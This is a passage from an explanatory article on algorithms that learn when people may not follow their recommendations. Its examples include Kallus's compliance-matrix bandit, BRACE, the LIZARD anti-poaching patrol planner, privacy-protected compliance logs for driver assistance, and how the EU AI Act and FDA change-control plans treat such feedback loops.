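An algorithm that learns only from recommendations selects the simple drug because clinicians rarely give the complicated one. One that learns only from the treatments received also selects the simple drug, because everyone who got the complicated one was severely ill. Neither selects the treatment that would raise recovery to 80%.

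Kallus's method uses both kinds of information:

1. Recommend every treatment to enough patients.
2. For each recommendation, record the average outcome and the share of patients who got each treatment.
3. Write each average outcome as a mixture of the treatments' unknown effects.
4. Solve these equations for the effects.
5. Recommend the treatment that looks best, but keep trying the others occasionally.

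For the complicated drug, the equation is 56 = 0.2 × (recovery with the drug) + 0.8 × 50, which gives a recovery rate of 80% with the drug. The shares form a compliance matrix, and inverting it solves the equations.

The method extends the complier-effect formula to several treatments, but it needs the stronger assumption that the average difference between any two treatments is the same for every kind of complier. If the complicated drug instead added 30 points for the 20% of patients who get it and did nothing for anyone else, the table would look the same, but giving everyone the drug would produce 56% recovery, not 80%. This would happen if clinicians were good at judging who needed the drug.

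Low compliance also makes the estimate imprecise. With 500 patients for each recommendation, the 95% confidence interval for the complicated drug would be roughly 52% to 108%, so the data could barely show that the drug was better than usual care.

Kallus tested the method on an invented problem with five treatments. The best treatment had an average value of 2, but recommending it produced only 1.2, while recommending one of three others produced 1.5. Unlike the standard algorithms, his learned to favour the best treatment. This is a useful demonstration of the principle, but he simulated only one run. His mathematical guarantees also require a setting that depends on quantities the experimenter doesn't know in advance, and the version that estimates this setting has no guarantee.

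### Today's patients or a better treatment later

In the three-treatment example, recommending the complicated drug lowers the recovery rate from 59% to 56% while clinicians resist it. Kallus proves that if the best recommendation differs from the best treatment for compliers, every algorithm will keep falling short on at least one of the two goals. He prefers to learn about the treatment, because more people may accept it once there is good evidence that it works.

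Della Penna (2026), in *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?*, argues that researchers should choose the goal before the algorithm. In one example, two treatments each suit half the patients, and only the clinician can tell who needs which. Giving every patient the same treatment succeeds half the time, while a recommendation that prompts clinicians to use their judgment succeeds every time. If clinicians will remain free to use their judgment, knowing which recommendation works best is more useful than knowing which treatment is better on average.

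Della Penna's algorithm, BRACE, tries all the recommendations equally often until one is clearly ahead. It solves the equations for the treatments only if the compliance matrix passes a reliability check. Otherwise, it reports that the effect could lie anywhere in the possible range, which would be sensible for a drug whose estimated recovery rate runs from 52% to 108%. Della Penna tested BRACE only in artificial settings.

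### Patrols that find snares and gather data

Xu, Bondi and colleagues (2021), in *Dual-Mandate Patrols*, first considered filling the gaps in a park's records by sending patrols wherever predictions were least certain. Conservation experts told them that rangers couldn't spare time purely for gathering data while poachers were setting snares.

The researchers then developed LIZARD, a bandit algorithm with both aims. For each square and level of patrol effort, it starts with the score

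average finds + √(3 ln t / 2n)

where t is the day and n is the number of patrols at that level. The second part is a bonus for uncertainty. On day 100, a square with finds on 30% of 50 patrols scores 0.30 + 0.37 = 0.67. A square with no finds on five patrols scores 1.18, so the program prefers it. The bonus shrinks as patrols accumulate, and the program gradually returns to the squares with the most finds.

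In LIZARD, a low score for one square also limits the score of any other with nearly the same terrain and animal density, so rangers needn't explore both thoroughly. The program uses past finds too, but ignores the number of past patrols when it calculates the bonus. Rangers have usually visited the good squares most, so counting those patrols would send them to poor squares for a long time just to even out the patrol counts.

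Xu and colleagues tested LIZARD in simulations based on records from Srepok. They scored each method on a scale where 0 matched a fixed plan based on about two months of past data and 100 matched the best possible plan. With one team and 25 squares, LIZARD scored 80 after 200 days and 93 after 500, while a bandit method that ignored similarities scored 45 and 57. With ten teams and 100 squares, LIZARD scored 57 and 72.

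The fixed plan is a weak comparison because it never uses new data, so some of LIZARD's advantage comes just from updating. The simulated poachers also don't move their snares in response to patrols, as real ones might.

### If rangers skip the exploratory visits

LIZARD's published procedure counts planned effort as completed. Suppose it repeatedly assigns rangers to a remote square, but they never go and the log records no finds. By day 500, after 43 skipped visits, the square's score has dropped to about 0.47, the same as that of a familiar square with finds on 25% of 200 patrols. After one more skipped visit, the remote square ranks below the familiar one, although nobody has searched it.

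The error can spread, because a low score for the remote square also limits the scores of squares like it.

Recording actual effort fixes the false evidence but leaves the square uncertain, so the program may recommend it every day, and each refusal wastes part of the plan. Park managers then have to find out why rangers won't go. If a river blocks the way, the program could choose a similar square that rangers can reach. But that square would be a poor substitute if poachers use the remote one because rangers never go there.

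### Compliance logs as staff surveillance

An employer can also use a detailed log to see where each ranger went, how long each officer stopped and which doctor rejects the most advice. Staff may resent this. The tracked officers in Birmingham disliked their patrols, perhaps because of the tracking, though their strict schedule could also explain it.

Surveillance can also make the data less reliable. A doctor who expects questions about every override has a reason to accept doubtful advice, or to pick whichever explanation attracts least attention. An employer could promise not to use the log for discipline and remove names before engineers see it. But a system can't fully hide who made a decision if it also has to learn how good that person's decisions are. The method that Singh and colleagues propose needs to link each clinician's decisions because it gives more weight to skilled clinicians.

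### Learning compliance from noisy records

Ma and colleagues propose a way for a program to learn how people respond to advice without access to their exact actions. Their example is a driver-assistance system that recommends one of five accelerations. The best action is to speed up gently, but at 45% compliance the best advice is to hold a steady speed, because when simulated drivers reject advice to speed up gently, most of them brake instead.

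A trusted server stores what drivers did after each recommendation. A program queries the server about one recommendation at a time. The server picks 60 records at random, adds noise to each recorded acceleration and sends the results. The noise distribution is known, so the program can correct for the noise on average. The program then chooses which recommendation to query next and repeats the process for 100 rounds.

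The method provides differential privacy. Changing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance, δ. A smaller ε gives better protection. The table shows ε in the simulation at 45% compliance.

| Standard deviation of noise (m/s²) | Privacy loss ε | Largest factor, e^ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 15.6 | About 5.9 million |
| 0.65 | 4.8 | 126 |
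| 0.70 | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.84 | 2.3 |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.6 |

The guarantee is almost meaningless at the lowest noise level, yet that is where Ma and colleagues show that their method beats advice that ignores compliance. Above 0.70, the chosen recommendations get sharply worse. Asking for more records each time helps, but quadrupling the number only halves the error from noise and makes ε about four times as large.

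The privacy guarantee applies to each record rather than to each person. At the highest noise level, a driver with ten records could face a privacy loss of about 4.5, a factor of around 90. A police officer could easily have hundreds of records.

The simulation also used 3.2 million synthetic records for each recommendation. By the paper's formula, the same number of queries to 3,200 records would raise ε from 0.45 to more than 400. A hospital ward or police district is therefore unlikely to have enough data for useful protection. The server also keeps the original records, so an employer who controls the server can still read them.

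The paper also offers a simpler and perhaps more useful idea, that a rough compliance rate can sometimes replace a detailed log. If engineers know that drivers reject advice at most 10% of the time, they can prove without private records that "speed up gently" is the best of the five recommendations. If the limit is 20%, three of them could still be the best.

### European rules on feedback loops

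Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or into use. According to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, developers must remove, or at least minimise, the risk that biased outputs will affect the system's later input data.

This is a fairly good description of police software that learns from its own patrols. It fits the hospital alert less well, because the alert is correct and the successful treatment distorts what the next version learns. It is also unclear whether a model "continues to learn" if it changes only when engineers retrain it once a year. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines the gap between the Act's legal terms and machine-learning research, which technical standards will have to close.

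These duties don't apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for systems in products covered by Annex I. The first group includes employment and law enforcement, and the second includes medical devices, according to the National Law Review. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the first date from 2 August 2026.

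The law-enforcement uses in Annex III of the EU AI Act mostly concern assessments of people or evidence, so software that only ranks city blocks may fall outside them. Even for police systems that the Act covers, developers' monitoring after sale should not include sensitive operational data, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Developers may therefore lack the patrol records they need to detect a feedback loop.

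Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can disregard, override or reverse its output. They must be made aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 12 requires automatic logs but doesn't generally require a reason for each override. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. A program that rates clinicians' skill from their overrides might itself count as high-risk, because Annex III includes systems that evaluate workers' performance.

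### Planned changes to medical software

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues wrote in their paper on hold-out sets that the EU treated every update of a risk model as a new score that needed approval. The AI Act is more flexible about systems that keep learning. A change doesn't require a new assessment if the developer planned and documented it at the time of the original one.

The United States has a similar arrangement for medical devices. The University of Miami's *Recommendations for the Safe, Effective Use of Adaptive CDS* had warned that software which retrains itself needed coordinated oversight that didn't yet exist. In December 2024, the Food and Drug Administration issued final guidance on "predetermined change control plans". In each plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises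 the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again for each one.

If a manufacturer following such a plan retrains and tests a model on patients whose doctors saw the old alerts, the new version can pass every accuracy check and still stop warning about patients who need treatment. The plan could prevent this by specifying, before the first update, a hold-out set or another sound way to estimate the risk without alerts.
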